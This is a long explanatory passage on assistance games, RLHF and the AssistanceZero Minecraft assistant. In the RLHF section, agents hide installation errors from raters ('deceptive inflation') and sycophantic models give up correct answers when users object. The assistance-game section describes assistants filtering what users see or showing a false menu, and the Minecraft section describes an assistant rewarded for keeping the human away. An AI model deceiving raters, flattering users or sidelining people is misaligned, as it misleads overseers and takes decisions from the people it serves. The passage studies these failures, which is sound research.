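Suppose first that the user sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. The user agrees after seeing a 2 but refuses after seeing a 1, because either kind of code loses on average over versions 1.0 and 1.1. The assistant can't improve on this by acting alone, so it always waits, and the pair earns (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

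If the user can see the full version number and the assistant still always waits, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on the others, which earns 7/6. The assistant can do better by running code A without asking and waiting only with code B. The user should then still refuse on version 1.0, where code B would lose 5 points, and agree on the others. Together, these strategies earn 8/6, or 4/3.

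With the extra information, the players can run the code in every case except the disastrous one, but only if the assistant stops asking about code A. Both players then do better, but the user decides about only half of the code.

Giving the assistant less information can have the same effect. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a codebase, which helps a novice programmer but may annoy an expert unless there are many bugs. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks when there are few or some. If it can't tell some from many, it asks only when there are few, because acting without asking is good enough on average across the other two cases.

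Limited communication can also reduce deference. Suppose the assistant may see any of three situations but can send only one of two messages. With no messages, the best policy might be always to wait. With two, it can tell the human which of two high-stakes situations has come up, and act alone in the third. Garber and colleagues show that if the third situation is by far the most common, one additional message can take an assistant from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. With a third message, it could report everything it saw, and always waiting would be optimal again.

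In these optimal pairs, the human can learn something from the assistant's decision to ask. Real users may miss this, so Garber and colleagues also study a human who considers only what they see themselves. Giving this human more information, or the assistant less, can still make the assistant wait less often. More information for the human can even lower the shared payoff, which may give the assistant a reason to interfere with what the human sees.

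The optimal pair earns the most shared reward by definition, but its assistant sometimes acts alone. Garber and colleagues consider this a concern because a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, and a designer might reasonably give up some expected reward to keep the human in charge. They leave open how often situations like their examples occur in practice.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes that trade explicit by giving an agent separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference above task reward, and extends the guarantees to tasks with many steps. In the file deletion game, such an agent would ask about legacy code as well as modern code. If it couldn't tell the user which kind it had, always asking would lower the average payoff by three quarters of a point.

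## Learning from human feedback described as a game

Few everyday AI assistants were built by solving an assistance game. Developers more often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a system's answers and the system learns to produce the kind they pick. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the models tuned with RLHF or one of its variants.

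### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that can already write answers. It then has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and a person called a *rater* picks the better one. Raters repeat this for many prompts.
2. Developers fit a *reward model*, r, which gives every answer a score. They look for the scores that best predict the raters' picks under the rule P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).
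3. Developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The rule in the second step is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It is the noisily rational human model from the kitchen example, applied to a choice between two answers.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. Answer A gives the time, and answer B gives the time after three unrelated paragraphs. If raters pick A in 73 percent of comparisons, A's fitted score is about 1 higher than B's, because the logistic function gives σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Only the difference between the scores affects the fit, so scores of 1 and 0 fit the comparisons as well as scores of 101 and 100.

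In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give the ideal result of the third step:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(k × score)

The number k sets how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. If the original model writes A 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent, the trained model writes A 65 percent of the time with k = 2 and 97 percent with k = 5. Developers can get a similar effect without the third step by having the original model write N answers and returning the one with the highest score. With N = 10, the user would get A 89 percent of the time.

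Learning from human feedback can work very well. Lang and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Skalse and co-workers about raters who see everything that happens and choose by the Bradley–Terry rule. With enough comparisons, these raters' choices determine the total reward of every possible course of events up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

### What the agent is paid for

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows how to write RLHF as an assistance game. The human player knows θ and watches pairs of attempts by the assistant, and their only action is to pick the better attempt in each pair. The assistant then adopts the policy that maximises its estimate of the shared reward.

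During RLHF training, the human supplies data. Once developers have fitted the reward model, the agent's payoff is the score that model assigns. In the kitchen example, the robot in the assistance game received 5 points if the drink suited the person, whereas a robot trained by RLHF receives whatever score the reward model gives the drink. If raters judged drinks from photographs and liked thick foam, the RLHF robot would receive a higher score for a frothy coffee than for the tea the person wanted.

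Hadfield-Menell calls this kind of failure *overoptimisation* and compares it to universities that reward good grades in the hope that students will gain knowledge, but get organised cheating instead. The machine has no access to the true goal, so it can't detect the gap between that goal and its own, and it isn't trying to cheat. The dissertation proves that, under fairly general conditions, optimising a fixed description of what someone wants leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person if the description leaves out something they care about and everything draws on the same limited resources. One remedy is to keep revising the objective while the machine is running.

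### Learning and acting in one policy

In the 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Rohin Shah and co-workers made a broader case against learning a reward first and optimising it afterwards. Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, explained it in an interview on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL. A *reward learning* system has one module that estimates what the human wants and another that acts on the estimate. An assistance policy does both jobs at once, so it can plan to act now, learn something later and then act on what it has learned.

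In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. Suppose the crust takes an hour, the filling and baking take another, and Alice gets home in an hour. A reward learning robot can guess now and finish in two hours, probably with the wrong pie, or wait to ask Alice and finish in three. A robot with an assistance policy makes the crust first, asks Alice when she gets home, and finishes the right pie in two hours. The robot arm that moved forward between two cups also made progress before it knew the goal, but it could not plan to ask a question.

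An assistance policy also leads to better questions, because the agent asks only when the answer might change what it does. If a module's only job is to estimate θ, any question about Alice's preferences can be useful, whether it concerns when she likes to eat dinner or what colour she would paint the house. An agent following an assistance policy can leave questions about unlikely situations until those situations become likely.

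A robot following an assistance policy can learn from what people do during a task. When Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot can fetch the mixing bowl. A reward learning robot would watch her bake the whole pie before helping with the next one.

Shah and co-workers considered a frequent suggestion, which is to alternate between the two modules, with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting. This doesn't give the same benefits. The modules still don't communicate, so the acting module can't plan around an answer that the learning module will get later.

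Reward learning is a special case of assistance in which the game is divided into two phases. In the first, the human and the robot only communicate. In the second, the robot acts and learns nothing more from the human. The best policy for this game is to learn as much as possible and then maximise expected reward under the resulting belief, which is what a reward learning system does. Removing the division only adds to the policies the robot can choose from, so the best assistance policy can never do worse than the best reward learning policy.

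Finding that policy is hard. Shah treats the game as a POMDP, as Fern and colleagues did, and maintaining a belief over every reward function Alice could have quickly becomes intractable. The argument compares ideal agents, and Shah says it doesn't show how to build one.

It is also an argument about how a finished system should behave, which is separate from how developers train it. Developers could use RLHF to train a chat assistant that behaves like an assistance policy, for instance if raters preferred answers that did the obvious part of a job and then asked one useful question.

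### Raters who like agreement

Raters sometimes reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues worked out when RLHF worsens *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false.

Suppose a user says that old window panes are thicker at the bottom because glass flows. The model can agree or correct the mistake, and before training it agrees 30 percent of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60 percent of comparisons, that answer's score is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. After training, the model agrees 39 percent of the time with k = 1 and 76 percent with k = 5, so a mild preference among raters can produce a strong tendency in the model. A larger k moves the model further toward whichever answer raters prefer. If 60 percent of raters had preferred the correction, training with k = 5 would have reduced agreement to 5 percent.

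Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when users judge the answers to their own prompts, as happens when a company trains on its users' ratings, but they didn't test this.

To measure how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues added a false belief to questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. They also cite a 2025 account from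 OpenAI, which attributed a regression in its models' behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the glass example, the smallest penalty that works is 0.41, which returns agreement to its pre-RLHF rate of 30 percent. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's systematic errors.

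Preference training only partly explains sycophancy, however. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of openly available models, from *base models*, which had only learned to predict text, to the released assistants. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins.

The base models already followed wrong claims in the prompt, and they followed a professor's claim more than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly preserved this ranking, but the released assistants differed from the base models in how often they gave up a correct answer when the user objected. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested dropped at most 20 percent of their correct answers, except for one model's least certain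 ones. The released assistants dropped more than half of their least certain correct answers and between 6 and 52 percent of their most certain.

Even this second habit doesn't always come from preference training. In the Tülu 3 models, it was strongest after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and the preference training that followed reduced it. In the OLMo 2 models, it grew at every stage.

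When the user objected by naming a wrong answer, the assistants switched to it 61 to 100 percent of the time, and several switched almost as often when they had been nearly certain of their original answer. An assistant following Bayes' rule would switch less often the more certain it was, so Yao and colleagues describe this behavior as compliance rather than learning from evidence. One model, Qwen2.5, did switch less often when it was more certain. The main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so the percentages may not apply to today's leading assistants.

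### When raters see only part of what happened

An unbiased rater can still reward the wrong thing. When a model runs commands or searches the web, the rater may see only a log or summary of its work. Lang and colleagues describe an agent that has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. It can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that discards any error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

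As an invented example, suppose the installation works half the time and success is worth 6. A failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −4 because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. Skipping CUDA is worth 0. The rater assumes that a silent log means a hidden failure 25 percent of the time and a skipped installation 75 percent, so they value a silent log at 0.25 × (−4) = −1.

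| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −1 |
| Installs it and shows errors | 2 | 2 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 1 | 2.5 |

RLHF maximises the right-hand column, so the agent learns to hide errors, even though showing them is worth twice as much. It would learn to show them if the rater believed that more than half of silent logs came from hidden failures. By the end of training, every silent log comes from a hidden failure, but the reward model still reflects the rater's original guess.

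Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Compared with the best policy, the agent's policy looks better to the rater and makes the rater overestimate the results by more. Suspicious raters can cause the opposite fault. In a second example, the agent installs the NumPy package, and the normal log shows nothing when this succeeds. A rater who takes this to mean that the agent skipped the job will reward it for printing a long, detailed log that nobody wants to read. They call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

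They prove that these two faults cover every such case if the same events always look the same to the rater. When RLHF ranks a suboptimal policy highest and an optimal policy lower, the suboptimal policy must show at least one of the two faults compared with the optimal one. The same holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that has no separate reward model.

Developers could try to account for what raters don't see. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF chose a bad policy, Lang and colleagues gave the learning method a correct model of the simulated rater's beliefs. It then found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those to luck. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors, so developers can infer from the rater's choices only an average value for the two kinds of success. A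 reward function that assigns an enormous value to success with errors discarded, and a correspondingly low value to ordinary success, fits those choices equally well. An agent that learned this function would hide errors even with a perfect model of the rater.

The beliefs of real raters are much harder to specify than those of simulated raters. Emmons and colleagues cite two sets of experiments from 2024 in which language models learned to mislead the people whose feedback trained them.

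### Would a shared reward stop the hiding?

An agent in an assistance game gains nothing by merely appearing to perform well. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which trains a Minecraft building assistant, makes the stronger claim that assistance games remove incentives for deception. Emmons and colleagues tested a version of this idea by asking whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goal would ever reduce what the human can see.

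In the first example, an assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and both players earn 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation and both earn 0.5 on average, so the assistant reveals its errors in the optimal policy pair.

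Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes with observations* if some other action would have the same effect on the world and on the reward but give the human more information. They prove that if the assistant knows nothing the human doesn't, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference. An assistant that does know something the human doesn't may need to interfere to communicate it. Even without such knowledge, an assistant may have a reason to interfere if the human considers only the immediate reward or makes mistakes.

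An assistant can convey information through its actions. Suppose a user asks for a list of CUDA versions to install. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with the user's other software but can't send a message, so it removes the incompatible ones from the list. If four of the ten available versions are compatible, a user choosing at random succeeds 40 percent of the time with the full list and always with the filtered one. Every optimal policy pair in this game includes some filtering.

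Each deletion removes information, but a user who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, which accounts for what the human can infer from knowing the policy. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere in this sense. If the assistant can send messages freely, it doesn't need to filter the list.

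A user is choosing between two computers for a job. Both are built around ordinary processors, but they come from different makers, and the user slightly prefers one maker. Later, the assistant will have to choose between a machine of this kind and one built around graphics processors. The user strongly prefers one of these two kinds, but the assistant doesn't know which. It can find out now by relabelling one of the two computers as a graphics machine and seeing which the user picks.

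Suppose the right maker is worth 1 point and the right kind of machine is worth 10. With an honest menu, the user gets the right maker and the assistant guesses the kind, for 1 + 5 = 6 points on average. With the false menu, the user gets a maker at random and the right kind later, for 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 on average. Asking the user would earn 11, minus a penalty for the time and attention the question takes. The false menu is better than asking only if that penalty is more than half a point. Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden. They prove that if both players can send each other messages without penalty, they can do as well as possible without any interference.

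**The human makes mistakes.** A user chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The user can learn which setting is better and by how much from the full manual, or only which is better from a short summary. After reading the summary, the user expects the better setting to be worth 4. A noisily rational user with β = 1 earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The summary leads to higher earnings because users in this model choose the worse setting more often when they know the difference in value is small, and those who read only the summary don't know when it is.

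In a simulation, the assistant could hide some of five products from a shopper. When it knew nothing the shopper didn't, hiding products only lowered the reward. When it had some information of its own and the shopper chose almost at random, it did best by hiding as many as it could, in effect making the choice itself. As with the toddler in the self-driving car, the assistant's best action depends on its model of the human, so an assistant that underestimated its user's judgement would also take the choice away.

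Emmons and colleagues speak of interference rather than deception because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. The same knowledge would correct the rater's mistake in the earlier CUDA example. A rater who knew that the agent always hid errors would treat a silent log as a failure worth −4 and would correctly value hiding errors at 1 point.

By that standard, the filtered list and the short summary are harmless if users know that the assistant filters and shortens, and can ask to see the rest. Users who don't know may conclude that the missing versions of CUDA don't exist. That mistake does no harm in a game that ends with the installation, but it could matter the following week. The false menu serves the user's interests but is harder to excuse, because it shows people a choice they don't have. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants should disclose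 any interference and let users override it. The claim that assistance games remove incentives for deception holds for hiding failures in order to win approval, but a shared reward doesn't guarantee that the human sees everything or that everything the human sees is true.

### A game between two policies

*Nash learning from human feedback* is also a game, but the human isn't one of the players. It starts from a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single score. If raters usually prefer A to B and B to C, the scores imply that they also prefer A to C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that real preferences can form a cycle, with C preferred to A.

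This can happen even when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all these comparisons gives the three answers equal scores, so the reward model gives a policy that always writes A the same score as any other, even though two thirds of raters prefer C to A.

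*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the scores with a game between two policies. Each policy writes an answer to the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its answer. The aim is to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. In the example, a policy that always writes A loses two thirds of the time to one that always writes C. A policy that writes each answer a third of the time wins half the time against any opponent, so the equilibrium is for both policies to do this.

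A model can play against itself or against a mixture of its current and original versions. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that simple self-play can be unstable, proposes a more stable method, and tests it on language models.

One policy wins whenever the other loses, whereas the players in an assistance game always earn the same payoff. There is also no θ to discover and no human player who could teach it. Raters only supply the payoffs, so the policies learn the raters' biases. If 60 percent of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief that glass flows, then always agreeing with the user is the equilibrium, unless the developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model.

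## A Minecraft assistant trained on a hidden goal

Developers know how to use RLHF at scale, which gives it a large practical advantage over assistance games. The standard exact method for assistance games ran out of memory on a cooking game with four recipes, and most earlier experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and co-workers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained an assistant in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from cubic blocks. Their assistance game had about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

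### The building game

The human wants to build a particular house, and the assistant doesn't know which one. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid of cells, and each cell holds one of ten types of block, including air. At each step, each player can do nothing, move one cell in any of six directions, place a block or break one. Placing a block requires choosing a cell and a type, so there are over 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are available at any moment. The players can see each other's actions but can't talk. A game lasts up to 1,500 steps.

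Here θ is the house plan, which gives the right block for every cell. The plans come from *CraftAssist*, a 2019 project to develop a Minecraft helper that players could chat with. The project had no explicit reward function, and players judged for themselves whether the helper was useful and fun. It also collected houses from people who could build whatever they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger houses to fit the grid and set some houses aside so that they could test the assistant only on unfamiliar ones.

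The shared reward is the progress made at each step:

reward = block changes still needed before the step − block changes still needed after it

A correct placement or break earns 1 point, and an incorrect one loses 1. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign reversed, which would reward mistakes, but the accompanying text gives these values.) Suppose the assistant assigns probability p to a cell needing stone and 1 − p to it needing to stay empty. Placing stone there earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so it is worthwhile if p is above one half and no other action has a higher expected score.

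The assistant can add value because later rewards count less and because a human working alone may run out of time. Laidlaw and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.95, so a block placed 14 steps later is worth about half as much. Without discounting, a finished house would earn the same total reward whoever built it.

An assistant can give some kinds of help while knowing little about the house. It can dig out a foundation once the human has marked its edges, but it needs a much better idea of the plan to add the final decorations.

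### Why standard reinforcement learning built nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed the human's policy by using a simulated player. As in the joystick models, this turns the assistant's problem into a POMDP whose solution is a best response to that player. They looked for a best response with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant plays many games, and PPO gradually shifts its policy toward actions that led to more reward than expected.

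PPO easily learned to build a house it could see. When the house was hidden, the standard version built 0 percent of it.

Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy for PPO to learn how to predict the house and how to act on the prediction at the same time. If an untrained assistant places blocks at random and gets one in ten right, it loses an average of 0.8 points per block, while doing nothing loses none. The assistant can easily learn to avoid placing blocks, but learning which ones are worth placing is much harder because the shared reward also rises and falls with the human's actions, and even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong. The policy therefore learns to build little or nothing.

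Across 21 combinations of changes to the network and its training, the best assistant built 7.2 percent of the house, and the worst did so much damage that its contribution was −14.4 percent. One change trained the network to predict the house as well as to act, and adding it to the best combination lowered the assistant's contribution to 2.8 percent. PPO doesn't plan ahead, so it had no direct way to use the prediction when choosing an action.

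### A reward for the assistant's own work

The best PPO assistant received reward only for its own blocks, which removed the noise from the human's actions. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training on this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the human from acting.

Suppose a house needs ten more blocks, and the human and the assistant would each place five. With the shared reward, the assistant earns 10 points, before discounting, whoever places them. If only its own blocks count, it earns 5 points by sharing the work and 10 by keeping the human away, for example by boxing them in, and placing all the blocks itself. It would also gain from the human's mistakes, since it earns a point for each of the human's wrong blocks it removes.

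The warning is about what the reward encourages, and the paper doesn't report that any assistant blocked a player. But this small change, made to get training to work, removed the property that keeps an assistant in these games from having a reason to compete with the person it helps.

### Predicting the house, then planning

Laidlaw and colleagues' own method, also called AssistanceZero, keeps the shared reward. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. AlphaZero chooses moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The rules of Go determine the next position and the winner, but in the building game the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a house the assistant can't see.

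AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict both. The network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs:

- **Policy:** a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- **Value:** an estimate of the total reward still to come.
- **Goal:** the probability of each type of block in each cell of the finished house.
- **Human action:** a probability for each action the human might take next.

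The goal output serves as the assistant's belief about θ. It gives a probability for each of ten types in each of 1,100 cells, which takes only 11,000 numbers, whereas no computer could store a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. These 11,000 numbers are enough to estimate the reward for a block, because that reward depends only on what belongs in the block's cell.

The probabilities for individual cells don't show how the cells are related. If the walls are equally likely to be three or four blocks high, every cell in the fourth row has a probability of 50 percent, even though the house has either the whole row or none of it. The network can make up for this when it gets new evidence. If the human places one block in the fourth row, a well-trained network will raise the probability for the entire row.

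Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Starting from the current history, choose the assistant action with the highest score.
2. Draw a human action at random from the network's prediction, work out the next state, and estimate the reward from the predicted house.
3. Repeat until the search reaches a history it hasn't tried before, and run the network on that history.
4. Use the rewards along the way and the network's value estimate to update the estimates for the actions that led there.

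The score in the first step is:

score = Q + c × π × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the action so far, π is its probability under the policy output, N is the number of times the search has chosen any action at this point, and n is the number of times it has chosen this one. The second term leads the search to try actions that have a high probability under the policy output but that it has rarely explored. The constant c sets the weight of this term. During training, the search ran 100 rounds before each action, and the assistant was most likely to take the action that the search had tried most often.

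The network predicts the goal again for every imagined history, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting for the human's next move. Hindsight optimisation, the method that guided the robot arm, could not account for this.

AssistanceZero estimates the reward for a block the human places from the network's prediction after the placement. A person who knows the plan rarely places a block by mistake, so the placement is strong evidence about the house. Suppose the network gives a cell a 5 percent chance of holding a block, and then the simulated human puts one there. Under the old prediction, the block would be worth −0.9 points. If the updated probability is 90 percent, it is worth 0.8 points. For the assistant's blocks, AssistanceZero uses the earlier prediction, because the assistant's choice reveals nothing new about the house.

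### Training the network

The assistant plays a batch of games using the search, and then an optimiser adjusts the network to reduce the sum of five errors, each with its own weight:

- the difference between the policy output and the choices the search made
- the squared difference between the predicted value and the reward the players went on to earn
- the error in predicting the true house
- the error in predicting the human's actions
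- the difference between the network's new goal predictions and the ones it made during play

Laidlaw and colleagues added the last of these because the network tended to fit its predictions too closely to the houses it had seen most recently. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25 percent of the house with this term and 18 percent without it, though both figures are uncertain by about five percentage points. When the network had no memory of earlier steps, the assistant built nothing.

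The third error depends on the true house, which the training program can access but the assistant can't. The method therefore needs a large collection of goals that resemble what future users will want.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with the simulated player for 1,000 games:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | House built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
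| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human did about a fifth less work and the pair finished more of the house. The assistant did just as well when it skipped the search during these tests and acted directly on the network's policy output. The search therefore helped mainly during training, by giving the network better choices to imitate.

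### Which simulated human to train with

These results depend on a simulated human, and an assistant that suits one simulated human may not suit real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three kinds.

The first kind of human model learns from the reward. The researchers trained two players to build houses alone, one with AlphaZero and one with a version of PPO that approximates the noisily rational human described in earlier sections. The second kind uses *behaviour cloning*, in which a network learns to predict what people did in recorded games. The recordings came from five people who played 18 games, nine alone and nine with an experienced Minecraft player as the assistant.

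The third kind combines the two with a 2022 method called *piKL*. It uses tree search to find actions that earn reward, but favours those a person would be likely to take, according to the behaviour-cloning network. One setting controls the balance between reward and imitation.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured the accuracy of each model by its *cross entropy*, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the actions people really took. They also measured how much of a house each model built alone in a given time. The table shows the two reward-based models and the versions of the other two kinds that used all the recorded games:

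| Human model | Cross entropy on people playing alone | Built after 5 minutes | Built after 10 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, a cross entropy of 1.98 means that the model typically gave a probability of about 14 percent to the action a person took. The PPO model typically gave that action a probability of about one in 200,000. There are many sensible orders in which to build a house, and training a player only to build quickly does not teach it which order a person would choose. Carroll and co-workers had already found in the cooking game Overcooked that partners trained without human data can be poor models of human behavior.

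The behaviour cloning model predicted individual actions best but built too slowly. A small mistake puts the simulated player in a situation that the recorded people never faced, where its next prediction is likely to be worse, so errors accumulate. The search in piKL counters this by steering the player back toward finishing the house.

Tuning partly explains why piKL closely matches real people. The model built 60 percent of the house in five minutes with more weight on reward, and 36 percent with more weight on imitation. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a setting in between because it matched people's speed and predicted their actions well.

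A stronger test was to train an assistant with each of the eight models and then pair it with all the others. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two reward-based models produced the worst. The model that predicted single actions most accurately was therefore not the best one for training an assistant. Milli and Dragan had found something similar with their pedagogic robot.

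When piKL plans, it assumes that the other player will do nothing. Any teaching it does comes from imitating people in the recorded games, not from calculating which actions would inform the assistant. In terms of the block-building game, the assistant is trained mostly on a literal human. The assistant is also a best response to one fixed player, so the method doesn't search for the optimal pair of policies.

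### Human models for conversation

Developers who train chat assistants with simulated users face the same choice. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, gave each simulated user an intent that the assistant couldn't see, such as making a text more concise. Language models that were given the intent scored the conversations, and the assistant learned from the scores.

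One simulated user was an ordinary language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages from real users. Everything else about the training was identical.

The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing while comparing the replies of two assistants. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 51 percent of its comparisons with the original, untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the user model fitted to real messages won 58 percent.

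Testing with the role-playing user greatly overstated how good its assistant was. With that user, the assistant's average score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 during training. With the user fitted to real messages, it scored only 72.9, compared with 60.9 for the untrained assistant. The assistant trained with the fitted user did well with both, at 88.7 and 82.5. In a separate benchmark, using a larger language model as the simulated user improved training only when the model was fitted to real messages. Suh and colleagues suggest that the larger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person.

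Imitation alone worked for Suh and colleagues, but in Minecraft it produced a player that built too slowly. One likely reason is that Suh and colleagues started from a capable language model, while the Minecraft player had to learn everything from 18 games. More recorded games might help. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* presents a public Minecraft assistant that follows the AssistanceZero setup and retrains on recordings of its users' games, but includes no measurements of how well it works.

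### Comparison with other ways to train an assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL player for the rest of their experiments. They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training was based on how companies train language models.

The *pretrained* assistant resembles a code autocomplete tool. Its network learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a human's next action without seeing the house, and the assistant acted when it was confident of the prediction. The *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) assistant started from that network and learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped people in the recorded games.

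| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | House built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

A small example suggests why predicting the next action helps so little here. Suppose a wall needs 20 more blocks and the human is equally likely to place any of them next. A network that predicts the next action gives each block a probability of only 5 percent, too low for a confident prediction. If the network predicts the finished house instead, each block gets a probability near 100 percent, so the assistant can start with any of them.

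The SFT assistant was handicapped by having only nine games with a human assistant to learn from, far fewer than a company would collect for a commercial product. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the most out of those games. AssistanceZero needed few recordings because it could practise with the simulated human for about eight million steps.

The researchers did not run a full RLHF baseline, so the experiments don't show that an assistance game produces a better assistant than RLHF. They give several reasons for leaving it out. RLHF usually treats the assistant as the only agent, but the building game has two. Raters of language models typically compare single replies, and the Minecraft equivalent would be comparing single actions. More than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and a rater would struggle to say whether a step to the left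 was more helpful than a step up. The researchers also note that in language models, SFT alone can come close to RLHF's performance.

Raters could instead compare longer stretches of play, which would avoid the problem with single movements. Each comparison would take longer, but it would be a fairer test of the two approaches.

### Sixteen people and their houses

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each person had a different house to build and could view the plan as a transparent outline in the game. None of the assistants had seen these houses. After building the house once for practice, each person built it four more times: alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player. People get faster as they repeat a task, so the researchers varied the order. The participants didn't know which assistant they were working with.

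They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 | ±0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ±0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | ±0.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). The study, with only 16 people, was too small to reveal much about who benefits most, but it shows that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated human can help real people.

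Participants were especially impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one game it built the stone walls one block too high. The human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant broke the rest. The reward makes this a good policy. If the assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the walls should have a fourth row, placing each block in that row earns 0.2 points on average. If the correction lowers the probability to 5 percent, removing each remaining block earns 0.9 on average. Nobody had programmed a rule for corrections or given the human a special action for making them.

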